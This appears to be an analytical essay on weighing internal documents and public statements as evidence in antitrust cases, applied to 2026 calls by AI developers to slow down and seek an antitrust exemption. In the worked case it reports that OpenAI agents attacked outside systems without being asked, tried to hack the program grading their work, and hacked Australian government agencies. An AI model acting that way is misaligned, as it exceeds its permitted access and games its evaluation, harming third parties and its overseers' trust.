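A 2024 case about handbags shows how badly a company can do when its executives contradict its files. Tapestry, which owns Coach and Kate Spade, had agreed to buy Capri, the owner of Michael Kors, for $8.5 billion. The FTC said the three brands competed in a market for "accessible luxury" handbags. Mondaq's *FTC Wins Preliminary Injunction Against Tapestry/Capri Merger* reports that the companies called this definition "an exercise in gerrymandering".

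In court, some executives suggested that "accessible luxury" was an arcane term used mostly with investors. But the companies used such terms often and consistently in emails and reports, and had commissioned research that separated accessible luxury from "true luxury". Executives also played down the rivalry among the three brands, but the documents showed that people at each brand cared far more about the other two, and about a few others such as Tory Burch and Marc Jacobs, than about Zara or Louis Vuitton.

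Judge Jennifer Rochon believed the documents and dismissed executives' and experts' testimony about the companies' rivals as "platitudes". She gave no weight to "hollow promises" that competition would continue after the merger, and she blocked the deal. Bloomberg Law's *New York Gains Clout as Antitrust Venue as Handbag Deal Crumbles* reports that the companies then abandoned their appeal.

The law firm Morrison Foerster argues in *Tapestry-Capri Handbag Merger Halted by S.D.N.Y* (2024) that the ruling encourages the FTC to cherry-pick companies and leave out others whose products share the same features. Some mass-market handbags are leather, for example, and some true luxury ones are nylon or canvas. Marketing staff may also use a category every day even though customers would readily switch to products outside it if prices rose. Documents show whom a company considers a rival, which differs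 slightly from what the hypothetical monopolist test measures. Rochon had both kinds of evidence, since she also accepted the version of that test run by the FTC's economist.

A court could use the phrase "frontier model" to help define a market in an AI case, as one did with "accessible luxury" in a case about handbags. AI developers use "frontier model" constantly with staff, investors and governments. If a developer told a court that it competes with every company that sells software, its opponents would search its files for the phrase and for the competitors named alongside it.

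### What officials can demand and what the public sees

Forecasters can test a released model and read a prospectus. Officials and people suing a company can reach much more.

| Power | What it reaches | What the public usually sees |
|---|---|---|
| US merger review | Both companies' plans, emails and sales data | Very little, unless the agency sues |
| US civil investigative demand, a compulsory request before any lawsuit | Documents, written answers and sworn testimony | Very little, unless the agency sues or settles |
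| FTC industry study | Documents and written answers from several companies, even if the FTC suspects none of them | A staff report that often withholds names |
| Lawsuit | The opponent's files, sworn questioning of its executives, and outsiders' records | Rulings, open testimony and some exhibits, with passages blacked out |
| European Commission, under the EU's AI Act | Documents, answers and access to the model itself | Mostly the outcome |

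The most useful records for checking a claim about competition are often routine ones, such as the notes sales teams commonly keep on which rival they lost a customer to and why. A year of such notes from OpenAI would show whether its business customers really leave and where they go. Officials can also demand tests of unreleased models, which outsiders almost never see.

The FTC's January 2025 report on cloud partnerships came from an industry study under section 6(b) of the FTC Act. The FTC has to protect trade secrets, so the staff attributed views to "at least one" company without naming it. A forecaster learns that someone inside the industry doubted that many companies could reach the frontier, but not who.

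Merger reviews may now produce somewhat less evidence. Law360's *Assessing DOJ Antitrust's New, Faster Merger Review Option* describes a "targeted second request" that the Justice Department announced in 2026. A second request is a large demand for documents from the merging companies. A narrower one saves the companies time and money but could miss emails that contradict their claims.

Investigators can also demand records from companies outside the deal. In the handbag case, both Tapestry and the FTC subpoenaed The RealReal (2024), a marketplace for second-hand luxury goods, which then asked the FTC to keep its data confidential. Lug (2024), a private company, also handed over sales figures, but said it did so only with assurances of confidentiality. The ruling itself was published with passages missing, and Rochon (2024), in *Federal Trade Commission v. Tapestry, Inc*, gave the parties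 a week to say which passages the public could read.

Some evidence does become public, including evidence about companies that aren't on trial. The Google search case revealed OpenAI's estimate of its own market share and an internal OpenAI strategy paper for the first half of 2025, which described the company as leading in chatbots. The public version of the paper blacked out the name of a rival that OpenAI considered a threat, the detail a forecaster would most like to know. Musk's suit against OpenAI and Apple could produce more such records, as could Buist v. Anthropic, the suit over an alleged joint slowdown.

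Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act against developers of general-purpose models such as GPT and Claude. It can demand documents and, if these don't settle whether a developer is complying, test the model itself, if necessary through its source code. A developer that gives misleading answers risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers are for enforcing rules on matters such as safety and copyright, so the Commission couldn't use them merely to find out market shares. It has older powers for that under competition law, including surprise inspections.

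In 2017, the European Commission fined Facebook €110 million for a misleading answer about its technology. When Facebook was buying WhatsApp in 2014, it told the Commission that it couldn't reliably match the two services' users automatically. The Commission later found that this had already been possible and that Facebook's staff knew it. The fine was well under 1 percent of the $19 billion price announced for WhatsApp, and Facebook kept WhatsApp.

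### Where internal documents mislead

Google was preparing for future lawsuits by at least 2008, when its top lawyer, Kent Walker, sent staff a memo warning them against putting frank thoughts in documents that opponents might use in court. The memo also shortened the time for which Google kept certain chats. Edelman, in *Revisiting Litigation Alleging Google Discovery Violations*, asks whether the surviving documents are a "strategically-incomplete record". He is a critic of Google, but Judge Mehta had similar worries, writing that Google "trained its employees, rather effectively, not to create 'bad' evidence," as quoted in The Star's *In landmark Google ruling, a warning to companies about preserving evidence* (2024).

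Chats were a particular problem because Google, by default, deleted messages between two employees after 24 hours unless one of them chose to keep them. The Justice Department told the court that these deletions went on until February 2023, more than two years after it had sued. According to Above the Law's *Maybe Don't Tweet That Destroying Evidence Subject To Lit Hold* (2024), Mehta didn't punish Google for this, because he could decide the case without the missing chats, but he wasn't surprised that so few openly anticompetitive messages had turned up. Google has denied mishandling evidence.

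Companies can also hide documents that still exist. Under American law, a company generally does not have to show its opponents its requests for legal advice. Edelman, in *Google Android Tying Confirmed Unlawful*, quotes Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, admitting that he had marked emails as privileged just to show they were confidential.

When a company trains its employees not to write damaging documents, the absence of such documents is weak evidence of innocence. A damaging document from that company is stronger evidence than it would be elsewhere, because its author had reason not to write it. AI developers probably have fewer damaging documents than the companies of the 1990s did. OpenAI, for example, has faced investigations and lawsuits since 2023 and lobbies year-round, so it wrote few of its recent records at a time when it could expect no outsider to read them.

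Boasts cause the opposite problem, because they can make lawful competition look illegal. In 1989 a federal appeals court heard that an executive at Rose Acre Farms, an egg producer, had told a competitor that its days were numbered. Judge Frank Easterbrook thought such talk was of little use as evidence, because a company that plans to win customers with lower prices wants to beat its rivals just as much as one that plans to break the law. A message from an AI executive about "crushing" Anthropic would be about as likely from either kind of company, so its likelihood ratio would be close to 1. Chicago Bridge and Pitt-Des Moines's planning documents, which predicted that together they would "dominate", were stronger evidence because decades of sales supported the prediction.

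Employees also have their own interests. A research manager who wants more chips has a reason to write a memo telling the board that Google is about to overtake the company, much as the Air Force had a reason to predict 200 Soviet missiles. The memo is an ordinary-course document, but its author may still be exaggerating. Documents that the company acted on are more reliable. Microsoft's study of what to charge for Windows 98 was good evidence because Microsoft then charged that price.

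Rivals' complaints need the same care. A competing hospital had prompted the FTC's case against Hospital Corporation. Posner reasoned that if the purchases had made it easier for hospitals to keep prices high together, that competitor would have gained, either by joining in or by charging slightly less than the others. The complaint therefore suggested that the competitor expected prices to fall, which would be good for patients. Posner called this the chain's "most telling point" but still upheld the FTC's decision, because the complaint was only one hospital's opinion.

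An official can apply his reasoning to AI by asking whether the complaining company would suffer from the harm it describes. If xAI complained that a merger between two other developers would make chatbots more expensive, the official should ask why xAI objected, since higher prices could help it. xAI's actual complaint is that OpenAI's arrangement with Apple shuts it out, which would hurt xAI if true. That explains why xAI would complain, but it would also object to losing customers to a better product, so the official needs separate evidence that users are worse off.

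### A procedure for officials

Suppose a developer writes to a government department that a Chinese rival is three months behind, and asks for relief from safety rules. The official handling the request can ask questions, but usually can't compel anyone to answer them.

1. Separate the claims from the requests. For each claim, ask for the document behind it, preferably one from before the department announced that it was considering the rules.
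2. Ask what the company used each document for. A forecast that decided how many chips to buy deserves more weight than a slide made for a conference.
3. Compare the letter with what the company told investors and customers in the same months about the same rival.
4. Give little weight to anything the company could have arranged cheaply since it learned of the decision.
5. Put the same questions to a company with the opposite interest, and to customers, who may need a promise of confidentiality before they will speak freely.
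6. Ask a named executive to sign the answers, and point out any law that punishes false ones.
7. Publish the questions, the names of those who declined to answer, and as much of the deciding evidence as confidentiality allows.

An official with only an afternoon to spare should start with the third step, because much of what companies tell investors is already public.

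## A worked case: the 2026 calls to slow AI and the request for an antitrust exemption

In September 2026 the heads of the leading American AI developers said they wanted to slow down, and Anthropic's chief executive asked the government to help them do it together. Officials had to decide how far to believe them. The episode is a good test of the whole method because the developers made several claims at once with enormous sums at stake, and much of the evidence is public.

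### From June to November

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compared frontier models to airplanes. He wanted qualified outsiders to test the largest models for four dangers: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. He also wanted the government to be able to block a release. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) covered the essay on 10 June. Anthropic had filed a draft of its share offering earlier that month and released a new model, Claude Fable 5, in the same week as the essay, according to The Decoder.

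Three months later Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, went further and wrote that developers must slow the improvement of their models. He gave two reasons. Since about the summer, AI had been speeding up the development of its own successors. And in the Hugging Face incident, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked systems that nobody asked them to attack, and had tried to hack the program that graded their work. He proposed three steps:

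1. Every frontier developer gives a team of outside evaluators, such as METR, the access that its own employees have. The evaluators check that it keeps its safety commitments, and they report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones.

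Amodei acknowledged that the second step might conflict with antitrust law. According to the Associated Press, he wrote that the government should mediate the talks "or at least enable" them, which would require a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations".

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 10 June | Amodei's essay on policy |
| July | Two senators propose a narrow exemption for developers that share information about threats |
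| 12 September | "We Must Pace the Frontier"; Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind respond in agreement the same day |
| 14 September | Altman says OpenAI won't wait for an exemption |
| 15 September | FTC chair Andrew Ferguson says everyone should be "deeply suspicious" |
| 18 September | Four subscribers sue Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google |
| 29 September | President Trump and six companies sign a voluntary safety accord |
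| October | The Trump administration calls the exemption request "moat-digging" |
| November | Amodei's second essay proposes principles for a law |

*AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* (Mills, 2026) identifies the senators as Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the September accord as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. ABC News' *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police* (2026) reports that Trump called it "morally" binding, and Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* adds that the White House was considering giving it legal force. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project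 optimism and police yourselves." The accord fell well short of the slowdown Amodei had asked for.

In November, Amodei (2026) turned to legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, listing five principles: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own development, and a slower pace at the frontier.

### Three claims and a request

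The developers claim that the risk from AI is rising, that competition prevents any one developer from holding back, and that developers need a waiver before they can hold back together. Each claim could be true or false regardless of the other two.

Anyone who later scores Amodei's forecast should use his original wording, because summaries changed it within days. He worried that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Godoy (2026), in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, reported for Reuters that Amodei expected agents might be able to shut down the internet in as little as six months, causing billions in damage.

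The reported request also became broader. Amodei asked publicly for a narrow waiver covering conversations. In October, Law360 reported that AI companies had approached Congress and regulators about a "broad exemption" that would let them slow development together. Either the companies asked for more in private than Amodei had in public, or the reporter described the same request more loosely. An official would want to know which, because asking for more in private would be good evidence against the companies.

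Several others besides Amodei gave evidence that risk was rising. METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control AI systems, published an investigation of the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI also disclosed that its agents had hacked two Australian government agencies, according to ABC News. That admission hurt OpenAI, so it deserves more weight than a general warning. METR has an interest, because Amodei proposed that every developer bring in evaluators and named METR as a suitable one. But METR investigated the incident before he published that proposal, and OpenAI had already admitted that its model reached outside systems.

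The evidence on competition is weaker. In July, senior employees of several developers signed a statement about "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. Employees don't gain as directly as their companies do from blaming competition, though many own shares. However, OpenAI paused a large training run in August and cancelled a model in September without waiting for anyone else to slow down.

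Anthropic's position also shifted. In June its research institute wrote that Anthropic expected to "slow down or temporarily pause" if other leading developers verifiably did the same. In November Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". A slowdown is compatible with both statements, but a regulator who planned around the June offer to pause should ask whether that offer still stands.

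### Whether rivals may agree to slow down

The claim about the waiver is a legal one, so the developers' sincerity has little bearing on whether it is true. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the rule of reason, which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm. They condemn a few kinds, such as agreements to limit output, "per se", meaning without hearing any justification. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warns that a court could treat a joint pause this way, because competitors would be agreeing to stop developing and releasing products.

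Safety might not be a defence even under the rule of reason. In 1978 a society of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by telling the Supreme Court that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Court called this a "frontal assault" on the basic policy of the Sherman Act, which is based on the premise that competition produces better results.

Developers would have some arguments of their own. The Court's best-known warning about limits on output comes from a 1984 case about televised college football, but the Court applied the rule of reason in that case because a sports league can't exist unless its teams agree on some things. It still ruled against the league. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient where the danger is catastrophic and falls mostly on people who never bought the product.

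The legal risk depends on how the developers arrange the pause. Felstead's comparison draws partly on a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a failed safety test triggers a pause.

| Arrangement | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|
| Each developer decides for itself to slow down | Little, because there is no agreement |
| Each signs a separate contract with the same auditor, which runs the tests and triggers pauses | Moderate, because one developer's failed test stops another's work |
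| Developers sign a binding agreement to pause | High, because a court might condemn it without hearing the safety case |
| A law orders every developer to stop at a certain threshold | Little, because obeying a law isn't a conspiracy |

Antitrust law makes it risky for honest developers to make a believable promise to slow down. Such a promise is believable only if others can verify it and if breaking it has consequences. But inspections, duties to notify rivals and penalties are also the evidence a plaintiff needs to prove that an agreement exists. Developers therefore take the least legal risk by making vague, unilateral promises, which are the least credible kind.

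Safety cooperation that doesn't affect the pace of development is much easier to defend. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that developers have more room for it than the debate about a waiver suggests. Felstead (2025) worried in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that fear of antitrust scrutiny might deter even useful joint testing and information sharing. In March 2026, he proposed in Lawfare that the antitrust agencies promise to judge good-faith safety research by the rule of reason. The agencies had opened an inquiry in February into whether to replace their withdrawn guidelines on collaboration between competitors, according to a comment from the Mercatus Center.

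Most of the antitrust experts quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also preferred guidance to an exemption. Several suggested business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells a company whether it would challenge a plan. One pointed to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. The Chamber is a business lobby, and many of its members would lose from a slowdown because they buy AI, but the experts' arguments rest on cases that anyone can look up.

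However, a business review letter states only what the Justice Department intends to do, and it can't stop customers or state attorneys general from suing. Only a law can do that, and an existing one, the Defense Production Act of 1950, might help. It lets the president sponsor voluntary agreements between companies for national defence, and companies that follow an approved agreement have a defence against antitrust suits. The government used this power in 2020 to let medical suppliers coordinate during the pandemic. It is doubtful that the power could cover a slowdown in AI, since the purpose of the Act is to increase supplies.

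So the claim that coordination needs a waiver is largely right about a binding agreement to slow down, but largely wrong about sharing safety research. Amodei asked for a waiver for conversations, which fall between the two because a conversation about pace can easily lead to an agreement. Altman's remark that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption doesn't contradict Amodei, because Altman was talking about starting to give the public confidence in AI, and much of that work is already legal.

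### How public statements became evidence

Four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini filed *Buist v. Anthropic* on 18 September. They allege that the four companies behind these products agreed to improve them more slowly than they would have under competition, and that this lowers the value of a subscription. They want to represent all paying subscribers in the country, and they are asking for triple damages and a court order to stop the alleged conduct.

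The plaintiffs' lawyers built the complaint almost entirely from public statements, according to Stan's *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (2026). They describe the agreement as "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". In their account, Amodei's essay is the offer, and the replies from Altman, Musk and Hassabis are the acceptance. The confirmation is a statement on 15 September by Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google for several weeks. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says It’s Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) also reports Lehane's statement.

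The plaintiffs also argue that the companies showed they knew they were coordinating when they asked for a waiver, and showed intent when they went ahead without it. The first argument is weak. A company planning an illegal deal might ask for a waiver, but so might a company with cautious lawyers that wanted only lawful talks. If the second kind is at least as likely to ask, the request is not evidence of guilt. Asking the government for an exemption is also legal, even when the aim is to reduce competition, and the plaintiffs say they don't object to it. A judge may still let a jury hear about the request as evidence of what the companies were trying to do.

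Lehane's statement is better evidence because it shows that the companies were in contact before the essay appeared, and OpenAI gained little by admitting it. Free Press Journal's *Sam Altman Tells OpenAI Staff Company May Slow Cutting-Edge AI Development* reports that Altman had also told employees that OpenAI might slow down and seek coordination with other developers. But companies can discuss safety without agreeing to slow down. Since 2007, the Supreme Court has required plaintiffs alleging collusion to state facts that suggest an actual agreement, not just similar behavior by rivals. The public statements from September don't specify how much anyone would slow down, for how long, or what would happen to a company that didn't.

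The developers acted openly, which counts somewhat in their favour. Companies that fix prices usually meet in secret because publicity brings lawsuits, and in this case a lawsuit came six days after the essay. However, companies have sometimes used public remarks to collude, so openness does not prove innocence.

The plaintiffs don't claim that the safety worries are fake. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, said that AI could "kill us all" if private agreements between these companies controlled its safety. He has a financial interest too, since class-action lawyers usually take a share of what they win. If the case survives, his side could demand the companies' internal messages from the summer of 2026, which would be the best evidence yet on all three of the developers' claims. Until then, the suit gives developers a reason to say less about one another in public, so their silence about coordination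 since 18 September may only reflect legal advice.

### Who gains from a slowdown

Developers could profit from slowing down together even if AI were perfectly safe. In an invented example, four developers each spend $4 billion a year on training, mostly to stop customers from leaving for the other three. A developer that halved its spending alone would lose customers, but if all four halved theirs, each would save $2 billion a year without losing customers to the others. At a discount rate of 10 percent, that saving is worth about $20 billion to each company. Subscribers would get slower improvements for the same price, which is the harm the plaintiffs in *Buist* allege.

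Losses could easily be larger, because the trillion-dollar valuations at which Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares depend on rapid growth. A fall of 2 percent would cancel the $20 billion. Martin notes that AI stocks fell in the week after the essay, but this is weak evidence that investors did not expect a profitable cartel. Such an expectation should have raised the value of the cartel's members, but Anthropic and OpenAI had no listed shares. Many AI stocks belong to companies that sell chips or data centers, which would suffer from less training whatever the developers' motives.

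Rules can help established companies by keeping others out. Ferguson said the developers were asking for "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge". Trump, by contrast, said strongly implemented regulation would drive the companies "into oblivion and bankruptcy". The developers were serving their own interest if Ferguson is right, but speaking against it if Trump is. Both could be right, because some rules might protect the companies while others might hurt them.

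How much a testing rule burdens newcomers depends heavily on the size of the models it covers. Suppose the outside tests that Amodei proposed in June cost $20 million per model. That would add 2 percent to the cost of a $1 billion training run, which a serious newcomer could afford, but 40 percent to the cost of a $50 million run. Amodei would apply the tests only above a threshold of computing power, which would have to be high to spare most start-ups a prohibitive cost.

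The speed limits Amodei proposed in November could hurt or help the leading company. A cap on how capable any company's models may become would hurt the leader most, because the others could catch up, while a cap on how quickly each company may improve would preserve the leader's advantage. By most measures Anthropic was ahead when he wrote, so the kind of cap it supports in a bill will be more informative than either essay.

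### What each gesture cost

Embedded evaluators are the developers' most promising signal. A costly signal works only if sending it hurts careless companies more than careful ones. Letting outsiders watch model training takes a careful company some time and reveals some of its secrets, but it could ruin a careless company.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubts that placing evaluators inside AI companies would work in practice. Amodei compared the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but banks accept supervisors because the government requires them and can impose fines. Karpf also asks who would pay the evaluators. He has seen Anthropic advertise junior jobs at around $400,000 a year. If an evaluator earned a fifth of that, they could make about $320,000 more a year by moving to Anthropic, and a harsh report might ruin their chances of being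 hired. Karpf compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books while earning large fees from the company. He also quotes a critic, SE Gyges, who says that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it.

These objections would matter less if the evaluators could publish their findings without Anthropic's permission and if someone else paid them. Amodei wrote in November that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. Anthropic has therefore started to act on its commitment, but what happens when the evaluators find something embarrassing matters more.

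*Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Altman promised on the same day to match Anthropic's commitment. A promise made within hours requires no sacrifice until someone acts on it. Amodei says the White House accord also recommended similar steps across the industry. If every developer adopts them, having evaluators will no longer distinguish a careful company from a careless one, although the evaluators may still make both safer.

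Altman also said that safety concerns would delay OpenAI's share offering. A delay is expensive for a company that needs money for data centers, which could make this a stronger signal than the evaluators. But companies also postpone offerings when they expect a poor price, and an unlisted company has fewer disclosures to make. AI stocks fell after Altman's announcement, so the fall can't have caused it. It would be more helpful to know what OpenAI's bankers advised before 12 September. If they had already recommended waiting for a better valuation, the delay cost OpenAI nothing and is weak evidence of its concern for safety. The company can also end the delay whenever it likes.

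Anthropic did not postpone its own offering. Karpf thinks Amodei's concern is genuine but concludes that it "clearly takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions". That is a little harsh, because an honest company that expected the race to continue would still want money to compete. A company that cared only about profit would be slightly more likely to go ahead, so the decision counts slightly against Anthropic.

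In his November essay, Amodei claimed that Anthropic had often given up revenue, or a substantial part of its lead, to act on its mission. This general claim is nearly impossible to disprove. Anthropic publicly withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general sale in April, but outsiders don't know how much revenue it gave up or whether it had other reasons. The same claim would be far stronger in the company's prospectus, with a figure and a date.

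| Statement | Who vouches for it | What outsiders can confirm |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents attacked outside systems | OpenAI | METR and Redwood Research investigated the incident |
| Developers were working together before the essay | OpenAI | Nothing yet; the lawsuit may produce records |
| Evaluators work inside Anthropic | Amodei | The evaluators could confirm it |
| OpenAI delayed its share offering for safety's sake | Altman | The delay, but not the reason |
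| Anthropic gave up revenue for its mission | Amodei | That it restricted Mythos, but not what this cost |

### The critics and their interests

The same rules apply to the people who accused the developers of acting in bad faith. Ferguson chairs the FTC, which enforces the law the developers wanted relief from, and he works for President Trump, who wanted American companies to outpace China. Ferguson said he was giving his personal opinion and left policy to Trump. An FTC chair would object to almost any request for an exemption, so his suspicion is very weak evidence about this one.

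He found it especially suspicious that the companies wanted new rules and an exemption at the same time. That combination is poor evidence of motive, because a company would want both whether it was trying to shut out competitors or sincerely feared a race. A company that feared a race would want the rules as well as the exemption because an agreement among today's leaders is useless if a newcomer can ignore it.

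Accusations of regulatory capture predate the request for an exemption. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Sacks is a venture capitalist, and investors in start-ups gain from lighter rules. Amodei replied that Anthropic shared the administration's goals and would stand up for the policies it believed in. The California law that Anthropic had supported that year places its main duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. That threshold is hard to reconcile with a plan to crush small companies, though it doesn't protect a large company that is trying to catch up. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* made a similar accusation about the June 2026 essay.

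Jensen Huang of Nvidia has an even clearer interest, because a slowdown in training would reduce demand for his chips. In June 2025 he said that Amodei thought AI was so scary that only Anthropic should build it. Amodei denied ever saying anything like that. Nvidia sells to nearly every developer and does best when many of them are racing, so Huang would probably have said the same whether or not Anthropic wanted to keep others out.

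Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC before Ferguson, has no such commercial stake. She told ABC News that self-regulation by big technology companies had been "a proven failure", and she wants Congress to legislate. Her view was predictable, since she spent her time in office arguing that these companies were too powerful, but readers can check the record she bases it on. She also argued that companies can't present the incidents as a surprise if they knew, as some reporting suggested, that their agents might break out, and this counts against the developers whatever their motives.

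*How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the exemption request "a ruse". Hanley has worked for the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, so the label was predictable. But the paper also sets out how to organise talks on AI safety in the meantime, which suggests that Hanley and Rao object to the exemption, not to the talks.

Former insiders and conservative commentators have also used the word "cartel". Zack Kass, a former OpenAI executive, said the companies wanted "cartel-like policy", according to Information Age's *AI giants 'want cartel-like policy', former OpenAI exec says* (2026). He also called coordination on safety "a very hard problem", a milder view than the headline suggests. The Patriot Post's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) carried a demand that developers stop pretending they need antitrust law suspended.

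Opponents of the exemption had very different interests. They included anti-monopoly writers, most of the Chamber's experts, and Republican senator Josh Hawley, who said there was "no world" in which he would agree to it. Their agreement is worth more than agreement among companies with the same bias. It is good evidence that a broad exemption would be bad policy, but much weaker evidence that the developers are insincere, because a company can sincerely support a law that would be bad policy.

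### How the numbers change

The next table applies likelihood ratios to four claims. The starting beliefs and ratios are all invented. The last column shows the result when the most important ratio is low, medium or high.

| Claim | Starting belief | Most important evidence | Ratios tried | Resulting belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards are falling behind what the models can do | 0.50 | The investigation by METR and Redwood Research | 2, 4, 8 | 0.82, 0.90, 0.95 |
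| Within a year, agents could take over the internet with a botnet | 0.10 | Amodei's essay | 1, 1.5, 3 | 0.10, 0.14, 0.25 |
| Anthropic would slow down a lot if its rivals verifiably did | 0.40 | Embedded evaluators | 1.2, 2, 4 | 0.45, 0.58, 0.73 |
| Developers want the exemption mainly to limit competition | 0.30 | The report that they asked for a broad one | 1, 2, 4 | 0.34, 0.51, 0.67 |

The first row also includes ratios of 1.5 each for Amodei's essay and OpenAI's admissions about the Australian agencies. Without the essay, the middle result would fall only from 0.90 to 0.86, so someone who distrusts Amodei completely can still accept that safeguards are falling behind. The main risk in this row is double counting, because some of the evidence concerns the same company's agents and the same weaknesses.

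There is much less evidence for the botnet forecast. The incident shows that agents will attack systems without permission, but the estimate of how soon they could take over the internet is mostly Amodei's own judgement. He knows more than most people about unreleased models, which is a reason to try a ratio as high as 3. Even then, the claim has only a one-in-four chance of being true on these numbers, though that chance of such damage would justify a great deal of precaution.

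In the third row, Anthropic's offer to slow down gets a ratio of 1.3, because it is easy to make, and its decision to proceed with its share offering gets 0.8. These nearly cancel out, so the result depends mostly on the ratio of 4 for the evaluators. That ratio should be close to 1 if Anthropic can stop them from publishing criticism, but 4 might be too low if they can publish what they like and have already criticised the company.

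The last row gives the critics' suspicions a combined ratio of 1.2, since most of them would have been suspicious anyway. The result then depends on whether the companies asked for permission to talk about safety or for general protection from antitrust law. Officials already know which, because the companies approached Congress and regulators. Outsiders would learn more from seeing the requests than they have from the argument about motives, and publishing them would take the government almost no effort.
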